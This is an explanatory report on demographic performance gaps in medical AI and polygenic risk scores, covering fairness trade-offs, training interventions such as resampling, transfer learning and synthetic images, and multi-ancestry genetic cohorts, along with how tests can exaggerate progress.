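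Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' patient data. Both models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. A health system that has only cost data could therefore reduce the harm by leaving inputs out, but it can't know which ones to drop without evidence or assumptions about true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small sample, which could guide that choice even if the sample were too small to train a model.

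### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Some gaps follow arithmetically from differences in how often an outcome is recorded in each group. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both statements could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

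The same conflict arises in medicine. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group of 1,000 people and 10% of another. Suppose also that in both groups a model flags 80% of the people who have the disease (a sensitivity of 0.8), and half the people it flags have it (a positive predictive value of 0.5).

| | Disease rate 20% | Disease rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 80 |
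| Healthy people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| All healthy people | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

A predictive value of 0.5 requires one false alarm for every case found, so the group with more disease must have more false alarms, and it has fewer healthy people to spread them over. In general, if *p* is the disease rate,

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × sensitivity

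If predictive value and sensitivity are equal in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false alarms. More data can't change this identity, but a more accurate model can shrink the gap. If predictive value and sensitivity are both 0.9, the false positive rates would be 2.5% and 1.1%.

A developer can choose which measure to equalise. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% would flag 180 healthy people instead of 80 and lower the group's predictive value to 31%. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a compromise, giving the conditions under which a model can have equal error rates and still reach a minimum predictive value in every group.

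Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and writers disagree about which measure of it should take priority. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing a measure according to how the model will be used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second examination. A doctor who applies one cut-off to everyone needs a calibrated score.

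All these calculations rely on the recorded disease rates being correct. If both groups are equally ill but doctors miss half the cases in one group, the recorded rates will differ and the conflict will seem unavoidable, even though correct labels would remove it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Petersen and colleagues stress that developers need to diagnose the cause of a gap before trying to fix it. One method is to train the model on increasingly large samples and plot each group's error against sample size. If the error for the worse-served group is still falling steeply, more data should help. If it has flattened, the model probably needs better measurements for that group or a different prediction target. Chen and colleagues warn that a small sample makes it hard to estimate the error that would remain however much data was added, and the method also fails if the test labels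 are biased.

| Cause of the gap | More data from the group | Better or extra measurements | A different target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Yes | No | No |
| Markers that track causal variants poorly | Yes, if it helps to find the causal variants | Yes, by measuring the causal variants | No |
| Known variants that are rarer in the group | Only if other variants matter more there | Only if the study had not measured those variants | No |
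| Inputs that relate differently to the outcome | Yes, if the model can treat the groups differently | Yes, if a new input explains the difference | No |
| Unmeasured causes that matter more in the group | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Noisier inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Random label errors that average zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label bias | No | Only by measuring the true outcome | Yes |
| Different disease rates, with equal predictive value and sensitivity | No | Narrows the gap in false positives | Only if faulty labels caused the difference in rates |

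## Controlled experiments on training data and training methods

Researchers can test predictions like these by changing one property of the training data, retraining the same model and measuring each group's accuracy again. The test is cleanest with simulated people, because researchers know the true cause of every gap.

### Simulated genomes

Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, built datasets of 100,000 simulated people with 3,000 genetic variants each. Each dataset combined Europeans with one other group (African, admixed American, East Asian or South Asian), which made up 10% to 50% of the people. The correlation between the variants' effects in the two groups ranged from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A lower correlation means more conditional distribution shift.

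Kumar and Cui first trained one neural network on both groups together. The gap in R squared between the groups was close to zero when they had equal shares of the data or when the variants had identical effects in both. The gap was at least 0.01 whenever the smaller group made up 40% or less of the data and the correlation between the groups' variant effects was 0.8 or less. They then trained a separate network for each group. The smaller group's accuracy depended only on how many of its members were in the data, even when the effects were identical, because its network was trained without the European data.

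In the earlier single-marker example, the model had one weight for everyone, so balancing the data only moved error between populations. If this network had also had only one weight per variant, training on equal shares of the two groups would have halved the variation it could explain in each group when the simulated effects were unrelated. But accuracy for Europeans varied by less than 10% across all the combinations. The network therefore probably learned partly different rules for the two groups, which is possible because their variant frequencies differ.

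The results were much the same for all four groups, although African variant frequencies differ far more from European ones than admixed American frequencies do. Kumar and Cui conclude that differences in the inputs alone matter little. The design of their simulation made that result more likely, because it fixed the trait's heritability and gave the network every causal variant, so if some causal variants were rarer in one group, others could make up for them.

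Giving the network the causal variants also removed linkage disequilibrium from the experiment. Kumar and Cui did this deliberately, to separate the effects of the other causes, but linkage disequilibrium is probably a major reason real polygenic scores lose accuracy in people of African ancestry. The simulated trait values contained no errors that differed between groups, so the experiment can't test label bias. Kumar and Cui extend their explanation to gaps in chest X-ray and skin models, where faulty labels are a serious possibility, but the simulation provides no evidence about those gaps.

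### Changing a group's share of real data

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of real training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the number of examples fixed. Their models detected pleural effusion in the Boston chest X-rays, cancer in images of skin lesions, and toxic language in online comments. Each model had been trained on a random sample of the same dataset before the researchers continued its training on the altered sets.

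They measured how a group's accuracy changed with its share. A slope of 0.14 means that the model was 14 percentage points more accurate for a group when all the new examples came from that group than when none did. The slopes ranged from about zero to 0.14. The table gives the average for the two groups in each comparison. (The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases.)

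| Dataset | Groups compared | Change in accuracy as share rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.3 points |
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | +0.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60 and over 60 | +0.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | Portable and fixed scanners | +2.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal and side views | +3.4 points |
| Skin lesions | Women and men | +5.8 points |
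| Skin lesions | Different source collections | +12.9 points |
| Comments | Mentioning race or not | +3.7 points |

When Alloula and colleagues split the skin images at random, the change was −1.0 points, so differences of about a point mean little. Replacing white patients with non-white patients therefore did not detectably change how accurately the X-ray model identified pleural effusion in either group.

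Diverse X-rays may still help despite this result. The first round of training had already included both groups, and "non-white" combines patients who may differ from one another. The experiment also replaced some patients with others instead of adding more. It could not reveal label bias, because the test and training labels came from the same records.

Earlier experiments on the balance of the sexes in training data had conflicting results. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) recount in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that Larrazabal and colleagues found chest X-ray models were more accurate for a sex when it made up more of the training data. But Alloula and colleagues cite two later studies in which accuracy for women sometimes stayed the same or fell as their share of the data rose.

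Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why only some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data: that extra data helps groups that were scarce in the first round of training, groups for which the model did badly, or groups with an unusual proportion of positive cases. None consistently predicted which groups benefited. For example, patients with devices such as pacemakers made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data but gained little from a larger share.

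One proposal is that whether a model needs training examples from both groups depends on how differently it represents them. If its internal features are similar for ill patients from both groups, and also for healthy patients from both, what it learns from one group will work for the other. Otherwise, it needs examples from both.

They illustrated this with a model that classified handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the model represented red and green digits almost identically. Retraining it only on red digits barely affected its accuracy on green ones. But the model represented low digits differently from high ones, and its accuracy on high digits fell sharply when the training data included few of them.

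Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a group's share can matter. They measured the separation between groups on a scale from 0, for identical representations, to 1, for no overlap. If two training sets differ only in the groups' shares, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × separation + change in overall accuracy

With a separation of 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can change by at most 10 points. This limit is loose, since the separation between low and high digits was only 0.17, which still allows a change of 34 points. Better evidence comes from all three real datasets, where groups with greater separation gained more from a larger share of the training data. The pattern also held when the researchers trained models from scratch. They tried to show that separation was the cause by training a model to represent the groups more similarly.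 Separation fell by about 13% and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero, but this is not strong evidence because the slope was so small to begin with.

A developer could use this measurement before paying for more data. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images, balancing the new data by race or sex had little effect. Balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average accuracy by two to three points. The measurement might come out differently for skin photographs, where retraining on diverse images closed a performance gap between light and dark skin. Alloula and colleagues did not compare skin tones.

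Their experiments also don't settle whether racially balanced training sets would close the gaps that NIST found in face recognition, because they tested only yes-or-no classification. A face-matching program has to tell apart people within the same group, and may need many faces from that group to learn which features distinguish them.

### Methods that target the gap during training

A developer who can't collect more data can change how the model learns from the existing data. Resampling draws examples from the smaller group more often, so that each group appears equally often in training. If a dataset has 9,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, the model trains on each Black patient's image nine times as often as on each white patient's. Because resampling adds no new patients, the model may start to memorise the repeated images.

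Worst-group training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error, whatever its size. As the model improves for that group, the weight shifts to the next. This can help a large group that is difficult to predict, which resampling would not. It can also waste effort, because a group's error may be highest for reasons training can't change, such as a noisy measurement.

Adversarial removal is meant to stop a model from using race, sex or age as a shortcut. While the main network learns to detect disease, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the main network's internal features. Training penalises the main network when the second one predicts the group correctly, which favours features that reveal less about the group.

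Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared these methods with ordinary training. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston chest X-rays, covering four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with many settings for each. They mainly measured the gap between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

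Ordinary training left large gaps, especially by age. For enlarged hearts, the miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by 20 percentage points. Resampling narrowed the gaps in some cases. Worst-group training and adversarial removal could close them on new images from the same hospital, with about the same overall AUC and no additional patients in the training data.

The results also add to the evidence on shortcuts, because models whose internal features contained more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. For race and pleural effusion, the correlation was 0.71. Glocker and colleagues had shown that a model can contain such information without using it, but a correlation across many models is stronger evidence of use than the presence of the information alone. They had also found signs of a racial difference for pleural effusion. Still,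 the settings that change how much a model encodes about race may also affect the gap in other ways, so the correlation does not show that the encoding causes the gap.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because results get worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Suppose two groups each contain 100 ill patients, and a model finds 90 in the first group and 80 in the second. One method narrows the gap by lowering the first figure to 81, and another by raising the second to 86.

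| | Found in first group | Found in second group | Gap | Patients missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| First method | 81 | 80 | 1 | 39 |
| Second method | 90 | 86 | 4 | 24 |

The first method almost removes the gap, but nine more patients go undiagnosed and nobody in the second group is better off. The second method leaves a larger gap but helps six patients. Someone who compared only the gaps would choose the first method, which is the worse choice. Some loss for the better-served group may still be acceptable if the second group gains enough.

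Levelling down is a particular risk when developers train a model to equalise error rates, because raising the lower error rate is often easier than lowering the higher one. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often has this effect and can even worsen results for every group. Their fairer models had similar overall AUCs but lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. For the label "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates also had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.64 when the researchers grouped patients by race. We would expect such a conflict from Chouldechova's arithmetic when a disease is more common in some groups than in others.

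### The same models at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five other collections of chest X-rays, from Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent across sites. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnostic label and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

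The results varied widely depending on the diagnosis and how patients were grouped. For pleural effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked very well. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50.

A gap can also appear when a model is moved to a new site. A model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at about the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men. Testing the model only at Stanford would not have revealed this difference.

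The gap may reappear at new hospitals partly because of how it is measured. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that error rates at a single cut-off depend on the mix of patients, which differs at a new hospital. If that is the cause, a new cut-off might be enough to fix it. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the other sites add no evidence about it.

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use a model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing a model using only the Boston results, across 42 combinations of new site, diagnostic label and patient grouping. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial removal of this information also did best of the six training methods. But removing it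 is not always wise, because it can be medically useful. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

Distorting the training images is a simpler way to hide demographic clues, and it doesn't require recording patients' race. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays from 44,953 Boston patients. Models trained on these images contained less information about race, and the differences in their error rates between racial groups fell by 5.45%. This is a small improvement that would shrink a gap of 5 percentage points to about 4.7. The reductions were larger for age (13.94%) and sex (22.22%).

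### Transfer learning

Transfer learning starts with a model trained on the larger group, then continues training it on the smaller one. The second stage usually makes smaller adjustments, so the model keeps most of what it learned in the first. This is a compromise between training on everyone together, which lets the larger group dominate, and training on the smaller group alone, which ignores most of the data. The larger group can keep the original model, so transfer learning doesn't narrow the gap by making predictions worse for that group.

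In Kumar and Cui's simulations, transfer learning gave the smaller group better predictions than pooled or separate training in most conditions. It helped most when the smaller group had a small share of the data. Its advantage over pooled training was then largest if the variants' effects differed greatly between groups, while its advantage over separate training was largest if the effects were similar, because the European model was more useful in that case.

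Gao and Cui (2024) tested this on real patients in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*. Their neural networks used genetic variants and facts such as age, sex, smoking or family history to predict whether a person had lung cancer, prostate cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUCs on the tenth of each dataset held out for testing.

| Disease and smaller group | People in smaller group | Europeans, pooled training | Smaller group, pooled | Smaller group, separate | Smaller group, transfer |
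|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, East Asian | 2,164 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Prostate cancer, African American | 3,248 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Alzheimer's, Latin American | 2,318 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Alzheimer's, African American | 1,503 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Transfer learning beat both alternatives in all four cases. For prostate cancer, it almost removed the gap. For Alzheimer's disease in African Americans, it raised the AUC from barely better than guessing to 0.60, still 0.12 below the figure for Europeans. The test groups were small, with about 150 African Americans in the Alzheimer's test. They all came from the same datasets as the training data, so the results don't show how well the models would work in another clinic.

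Logistic regression, a simpler model, gained almost nothing from transfer learning. Gao and Cui argue that neural networks transfer better because they can capture complicated interactions between variants, but that can't be the whole explanation. In their simulations, each person's risk was the sum of the variants' effects plus chance, with no interactions, and the neural network still beat logistic regression after transfer by 0.05 to 0.07 in AUC. The way they fitted logistic regression may have put it at a disadvantage. Geneticists also have methods for combining data from several ancestry groups in one polygenic score.

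A hospital with one model per group would have to choose one for each patient, which is awkward for people of mixed ancestry. Li and Cui propose a method that needs no groups. For each patient, the program finds the genetically closest people in the dataset and gives their records to a general-purpose prediction model as examples. There may be few such people, so it also adds others whose tumour data and outcomes look similar. Li and Cui prove that the best possible model of this kind makes no more errors than the best possible model based on groups. The proof doesn't cover models that learn from limited data. In tests on simulated patients and tumours, the benefit depended on the task.

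### Adding knowledge from outside the training set

Another option is to add information about populations that are missing from the training data. *Equitable machine learning counteracts ancestral bias in precision medicine* (2025) introduces PhyloFrame, a method for training models on gene activity in tumours. It combines the tumour data with maps of which genes work together and records of how genetic variation differs between populations. The idea is that a disease may disturb the same group of interacting genes in everyone, even if the individual genes that indicate it differ with ancestry. A model trained mostly on Europeans could then use genes that are also informative for other people.

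The researchers applied PhyloFrame to breast, thyroid and uterine cancers and tested it on fourteen datasets of varied ancestry. They report better predictions for every ancestry group, including substantial gains for underrepresented groups. As with polygenic scores, accuracy for people of African ancestry fell with genetic distance from the training sample, and PhyloFrame reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. The method still requires genetic data from many populations, although the people sequenced need not have cancer. TechTarget quotes Kiley Graim, who led the research, as saying of such methods that "they're not perfect".

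### Synthetic images

Image generators can now produce realistic X-rays and skin photographs. A developer can generate more examples of a disease in a particular group, then train a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together. The synthetic images add no new patients, but they can combine what the generator learned from existing ones in ways that are rare in the real data, such as showing a disease in a group with few recorded cases.

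Ktena and colleagues tested this on three kinds of images. For chest X-rays, they trained both the generator and the diagnostic model on 201,055 images from Stanford. On other Stanford images, adding synthetic X-rays cut the gap in AUC between racial groups by 31.7%, which would reduce a 3-point gap to about 2 points. On images from the US National Institutes of Health, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%. That collection doesn't record race, so they couldn't test whether the smaller racial gap would last at a new hospital.

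For skin disease, the researchers skewed the training data by including no more than 100 examples from one sex. Adding synthetic images raised the share of high-risk conditions that the model detected by 27.3% in a test set from the same American source and by 63.5% in Australian patients. The gap between the sexes also became 7.5 times smaller in the Australian test. But the generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so some of the improvement there may have come from real local data. The X-ray generator had trained on no images from the second collection, so its result is better evidence that synthetic images alone can help.

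In the skin experiment, combining several standard image distortions improved the detection of high-risk conditions but widened the gap between men and women. Wang and colleagues' distortions, by contrast, had narrowed such gaps in chest X-rays. Developers therefore need to test a distortion's effect on each group before relying on it.

For tissue slides, the groups were hospitals with different staining procedures. Synthetic images narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served hospitals by 20 percentage points, and they helped most when some hospitals had very few labelled slides. The researchers had created that shortage by removing labelled slides, so a lack of examples was clearly part of the problem.

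Ktena and colleagues say synthetic images should supplement real data collection, not replace it. A generator that has learned from only a few patients in a group may reproduce those patients or depict the group inaccurately. It also learns from the existing labels, so it can copy any bias in them into thousands of extra images.

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. The researchers made about 84,000 synthetic X-rays with a generator they had adapted to the Stanford images. As they raised the proportion of synthetic images in the training data, the racial gap in AUC fell from 0.062 to 0.010 and the overall AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. They measured the gap by adding up how far the AUCs for Asian, Black and white patients were from the median of the three.

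It is unclear whether these figures come from real patients. On the three real test collections, the highest AUC for the same network was 0.858, well below the lowest figure in this comparison. Rehman and colleagues also found that X-rays of different demographic groups looked more alike to the model when they were synthetic. If the test images were synthetic too, the smaller gap might reflect that similarity rather than better diagnosis of Black or Asian patients.

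## Results from collecting more diverse genetic data

Geneticists have recruited hundreds of thousands of people from populations that earlier studies mostly left out. Polygenic scores built with the new data predict better for most groups, but they are still much less accurate for people of African ancestry. For type 2 diabetes, the newest scores improved more, in absolute terms, for Europeans than for people of African ancestry.

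### The new cohorts

All of Us aims to enrol more than a million people in the United States, with a focus on diverse populations. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for Alzheimer disease* (Kurniansyah, Tasaki and colleagues, 2025) used a release containing the whole genomes of 245,394 participants. Approved researchers can analyse the data online.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Million Veteran Program, which passed a million participants in 2023. About 29% of the veterans in the large set of genetic studies it published the next year were of non-European ancestry. Outside researchers can usually get its summary results (the estimated effect of each variant) but not individual veterans' genomes. The Taiwan Precision Medicine Initiative has enrolled more than half a million hospital patients, nearly all of Han Chinese ancestry. African programmes have been much smaller.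 The best known, H3Africa, used money from the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust to support research led by African scientists, but that funding ended in 2022.

Researchers need some of these people to build a score and others to test it. The Million Veteran Program supplied data for building the diabetes and Alzheimer's scores described below, while All of Us helped to test them. Setting people aside for testing leaves fewer to build the score. The largest genetic study of diabetes had 16% more participants than the data used to build the new diabetes score, because the score's developers had set aside several cohorts for tuning and testing.

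### When pooling studies helps

The simplest way to use diverse data is to average the results of studies from different populations, giving larger studies more weight. Geneticists tested this in 2023 by pooling UK Biobank and BioBank Japan data in many different proportions for 17 body measurements and blood traits. They used the results to predict the traits in UK Biobank participants of East Asian ancestry. The pooled data gave more accurate predictions than British data alone in 92.4% of the comparisons with a modern method of building genetic scores, and in 99.7% with an older, simpler method.

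BMI was among the traits for which prediction improved most. With the older method, the score explained 2.3% of the variation in BMI among East Asians when it used only British data and 5.8% when it also used Japanese data. With the modern method, it explained 5.0% and 7.5%. Switching to the modern method with British data alone therefore helped nearly as much as adding Japanese data to the older method, and doing both helped most. Accuracy for British participants did not consistently rise as the researchers added Japanese data, so pooling could narrow the gap between the two groups.

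The exception was a pool with few Japanese participants, where accuracy for East Asians sometimes stayed the same or fell slightly. Other researchers had already found that adding a fairly small Ugandan cohort to UK Biobank did not improve results. As in the earlier single-marker example, a pooled estimate stays close to the larger group's effect when the other group supplies little of the data.

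In simulations, African populations needed larger samples than East Asian ones to get the same benefit, especially for traits that depend on very many variants. The simulations assumed that each causal variant had the same effect in everyone, so real traits may need even more data.

### How a score borrows strength between populations

PRS-CSx, the program behind the new diabetes score, does not average the populations together. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*. For each ancestry group, the user supplies association results and a reference panel, which is a set of genomes that records how nearby variants are correlated in that group. The program uses each group's panel to determine how much of an association to attribute to each of several correlated variants in that group.

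Next, the program shrinks the estimated effects towards zero, because most variants have little or no effect and their estimates are largely noise. The borrowing happens at this step, because PRS-CSx uses the evidence from all the groups together to set how strongly each variant's estimates are shrunk. Suppose a small African study estimates a variant's effect as 0.08. With only that study, the estimate might be so uncertain that the program would cut it by 95%, to 0.004. If a large European study finds clear evidence of an effect of 0.10, the program might cut both estimates by only 20%, giving 0.064 for the African group and 0.08 for the European one. The African figure is still based on the African study's estimate, and the European data change only how much it is shrunk.

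The result is a separate set of weights for each group, so with five groups, each person gets five scores. Researchers then use regression on a new sample from the target population to find the combination of the five scores that predicts best there, and they test the final score on a third sample.

This procedure can't make the estimates from a small study precise. If the true African effect in the example is 0.03, the program has preserved an error. When many of the African estimates are this noisy, the regression will tend to give more weight to the European score.

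Scores also depend on reference panels, and the standard panels cover about a million common variants that represent non-European genomes poorly. Huerta-Chagoya, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes*, chose a new set of variants and used more than 8,000 additional genomes to measure correlations between variants. Coverage of variants with a frequency of 1% to 5% in people of African ancestry rose sevenfold. In every ancestry group, the best score used the new variants, the new correlations or both. Reference genomes can come from people whose diabetes status is unknown, so collecting them costs less than running a new association study. Oselu and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy improved with panel size up to about 1,000 people and levelled off beyond about 5,000. In the same comparison, another multi-ancestry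 program predicted better than PRS-CSx.

### Type 2 diabetes

Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues combined 125 association studies covering 2.19 million people. They tuned the scores in one separate cohort per ancestry group and tested them in at least four others. The table shows the factor by which the odds of diabetes increase with each standard deviation of the score. A factor of 1 would mean the score does not predict diabetes.

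| Ancestry group | People in the association studies | Score from the group's own data | Score from European data | Score from all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 128,695 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Admixed American | 82,013 | 1.64 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
| South Asian | 87,223 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| East Asian | 400,683 | 2.19 | below 2.19 | 2.45 |
| European | 1,486,934 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

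For East Asians, data from their own group worked better than European data from nearly four times as many people. For people of African ancestry, European data from about twelve times as many people worked much better than data from their own group. Ancestry-matched data therefore seem to be more useful per person, but not enough to make up for a twelvefold shortage. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues say the sample size needed will depend on the trait and the population.

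In all groups, the multi-ancestry scores had larger effects than scores built from that group's own data. According to the paper's summary, they had larger effects than single-ancestry scores in general. But for people of African ancestry, the multi-ancestry score had no larger an effect than one built from European data alone, and for Admixed Americans its effect was slightly smaller. The multi-ancestry scores did predict better overall as measured by AUC.

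Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues also compared their scores with 55 published ones in All of Us. The next table shows how much each score increases AUC when added to a model that already contains age, sex and measures of ancestry. The middle column is for scores that use the new data but simply pool them, with a European reference panel.

| Ancestry group | Best earlier score | New data, pooled | New data, PRS-CSx |
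|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Admixed American | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| South Asian | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| East Asian | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| European | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.143 |

The new genetic risk scores for type 2 diabetes performed significantly better than the best earlier score in the African, Admixed American and European groups, but the differences for East Asians and South Asians could be due to chance. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Develop Genetic Risk Scores for Type 2 Diabetes That Work Well* therefore overstates the results by reporting that the scores consistently outperformed earlier ones in all five populations.

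The absolute gap did not narrow for any group. Between Europeans and people of African ancestry, it grew from 0.094 to 0.102. However, the figure for people of African ancestry rose from 24% of the European figure to 29%. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' simulations, enlarging only the European sample did not raise this percentage.

The middle column suggests where the gains came from. For people of African ancestry, most of the improvement came from simply pooling the new data. PRS-CSx and the better reference panels added 0.003, which was not significant. For Europeans, pooling added 0.003 and the more sophisticated modelling added 0.017. So a method designed to help underrepresented groups most helped the group with the most data, probably because it had more precise estimates to work with. This division is only approximate, because the earlier scores also used various methods.

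### Alzheimer's disease

The ε4 version of the *APOE* gene is the strongest common genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a polygenic score that includes it can seem to predict the disease well while adding little to a test for *APOE* alone. Kurniansyah and colleagues therefore removed the variants around *APOE* and accounted for the gene separately.

In a 2026 *Nature Genetics* study, researchers built a genetic score for Alzheimer's disease from European, African American and East Asian association studies and tested it on 26,874 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Sequencing Project. Each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds of the disease by 1.52 in Europeans, 1.34 in Caribbean Hispanics, 1.21 in African Americans and 1.14 in Hispanics with substantial Native American ancestry. There was no significant association in South Asians or East Asians, which the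 team attributed to small samples, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Scientists Build a Genetic Score for Alzheimer’s Disease that Works Across Ancestries*. The East Asian group had only 178 people, so the lack of a significant association there is almost no evidence that the score doesn't work for them.

The new score did better than earlier ones in African Americans, Caribbean Hispanics and a separate Korean cohort. In the Native American Hispanic group, an older score built from European data did better than the new one. The new score included no association study of that population, and data from other non-European populations did not make up for the gap. Kurniansyah and colleagues suspect that the older score benefited from the group's European ancestry and from chance similarities in linkage disequilibrium.

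These comparisons leave out Europeans, so they can't show whether the gap with Europeans narrowed. The earlier scores used data from some of the Europeans in the test set, so including them would have made those scores look better than they were.

A team led by Meri Okorie and Shea Andrews at the University of California, San Francisco, built another score with data from several populations. *Cross-Ancestry Polygenic Risk Scores Enhance Alzheimer’s Disease Risk Prediction in Multiethnic Cohorts* reports that a score based on one ancestry group predicted the disease only in Europeans, while the combined score also worked in other groups. The gap probably narrowed for people of African ancestry, because the combined score had some predictive power for them and the single-ancestry score had none that was detectable. But an earlier summary by some of the same researchers, *Genomic‐informed dementia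 risk reports for equitable personalized medicine to promote brain health* (Andrews, Okorie and colleagues, 2025), found that none of their scores worked in South Asians. The two teams' results are not independent, because both used the Alzheimer's Disease Sequencing Project as their main test.

### How a test can exaggerate progress

The Europeans whom Kurniansyah and colleagues left out illustrate a common source of false gains, which is testing a score on people whose data helped build it. Chance features of those people's genomes and health slightly shift the estimated effects, so the score predicts their health better than it predicts a stranger's. Oselu and colleagues warn that accuracy can be inflated by even a small overlap between the data used to build a score and the data used to test it, or by close relatives split between the two. Overlap is easy to miss when a score combines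 more than a hundred studies and researchers see only the summary results.

Choosing a score by its performance in the test group has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a score, all with a true AUC of 0.60, and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best version will show an AUC of about 0.64 on average, by luck. This inflation is larger in smaller test groups, and the smallest are usually the underrepresented ones, so a method can seem to help those groups most without improving predictions for anyone.

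Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues guarded against this by using separate cohorts to tune and test their scores. Their comparison favored the earlier scores, since they picked the best of 55 for each group after seeing the results. Kurniansyah and colleagues chose among several ways of building their score by looking at results in the sequencing project, then reported the chosen score's performance in the same dataset. When they also tested it elsewhere, the odds ratio was 1.35 in Europeans from the Framingham Heart Study, down from 1.52, and 1.35 in 897 African Americans from studies in Chicago, up from 1.21. These equal figures don't mean that the gap has closed, because the plausible range for the Chicago result runs from 1.05 to 1.73, and people were recruited and diagnosed differently in the two cohorts.

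Broad ancestry labels can also make a score seem more widely useful than it is. Oselu and colleagues report that a score's accuracy can differ sharply even between neighbouring African populations. The "African or African American" test group for the diabetes score came from biobanks in the United States and Britain, so a good result in that group is weak evidence that the score works well in Africa. African Americans also have some European ancestry, which may make a score built largely from European data work better for them than for people in Uganda or South Africa.

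Oselu and colleagues add that a test should measure the benefit of more data separately from that of a new method. A team that introduces both at once may credit its algorithm with an improvement that ordinary pooling of the new data would have produced. The diabetes results for people of African ancestry look much like this.

### Equal accuracy and usefulness

A score could be equally accurate for everyone but still useless, so Oselu and colleagues recommend judging equity alongside absolute performance. A doctor needs to know what a score adds to the information already in the patient's record.

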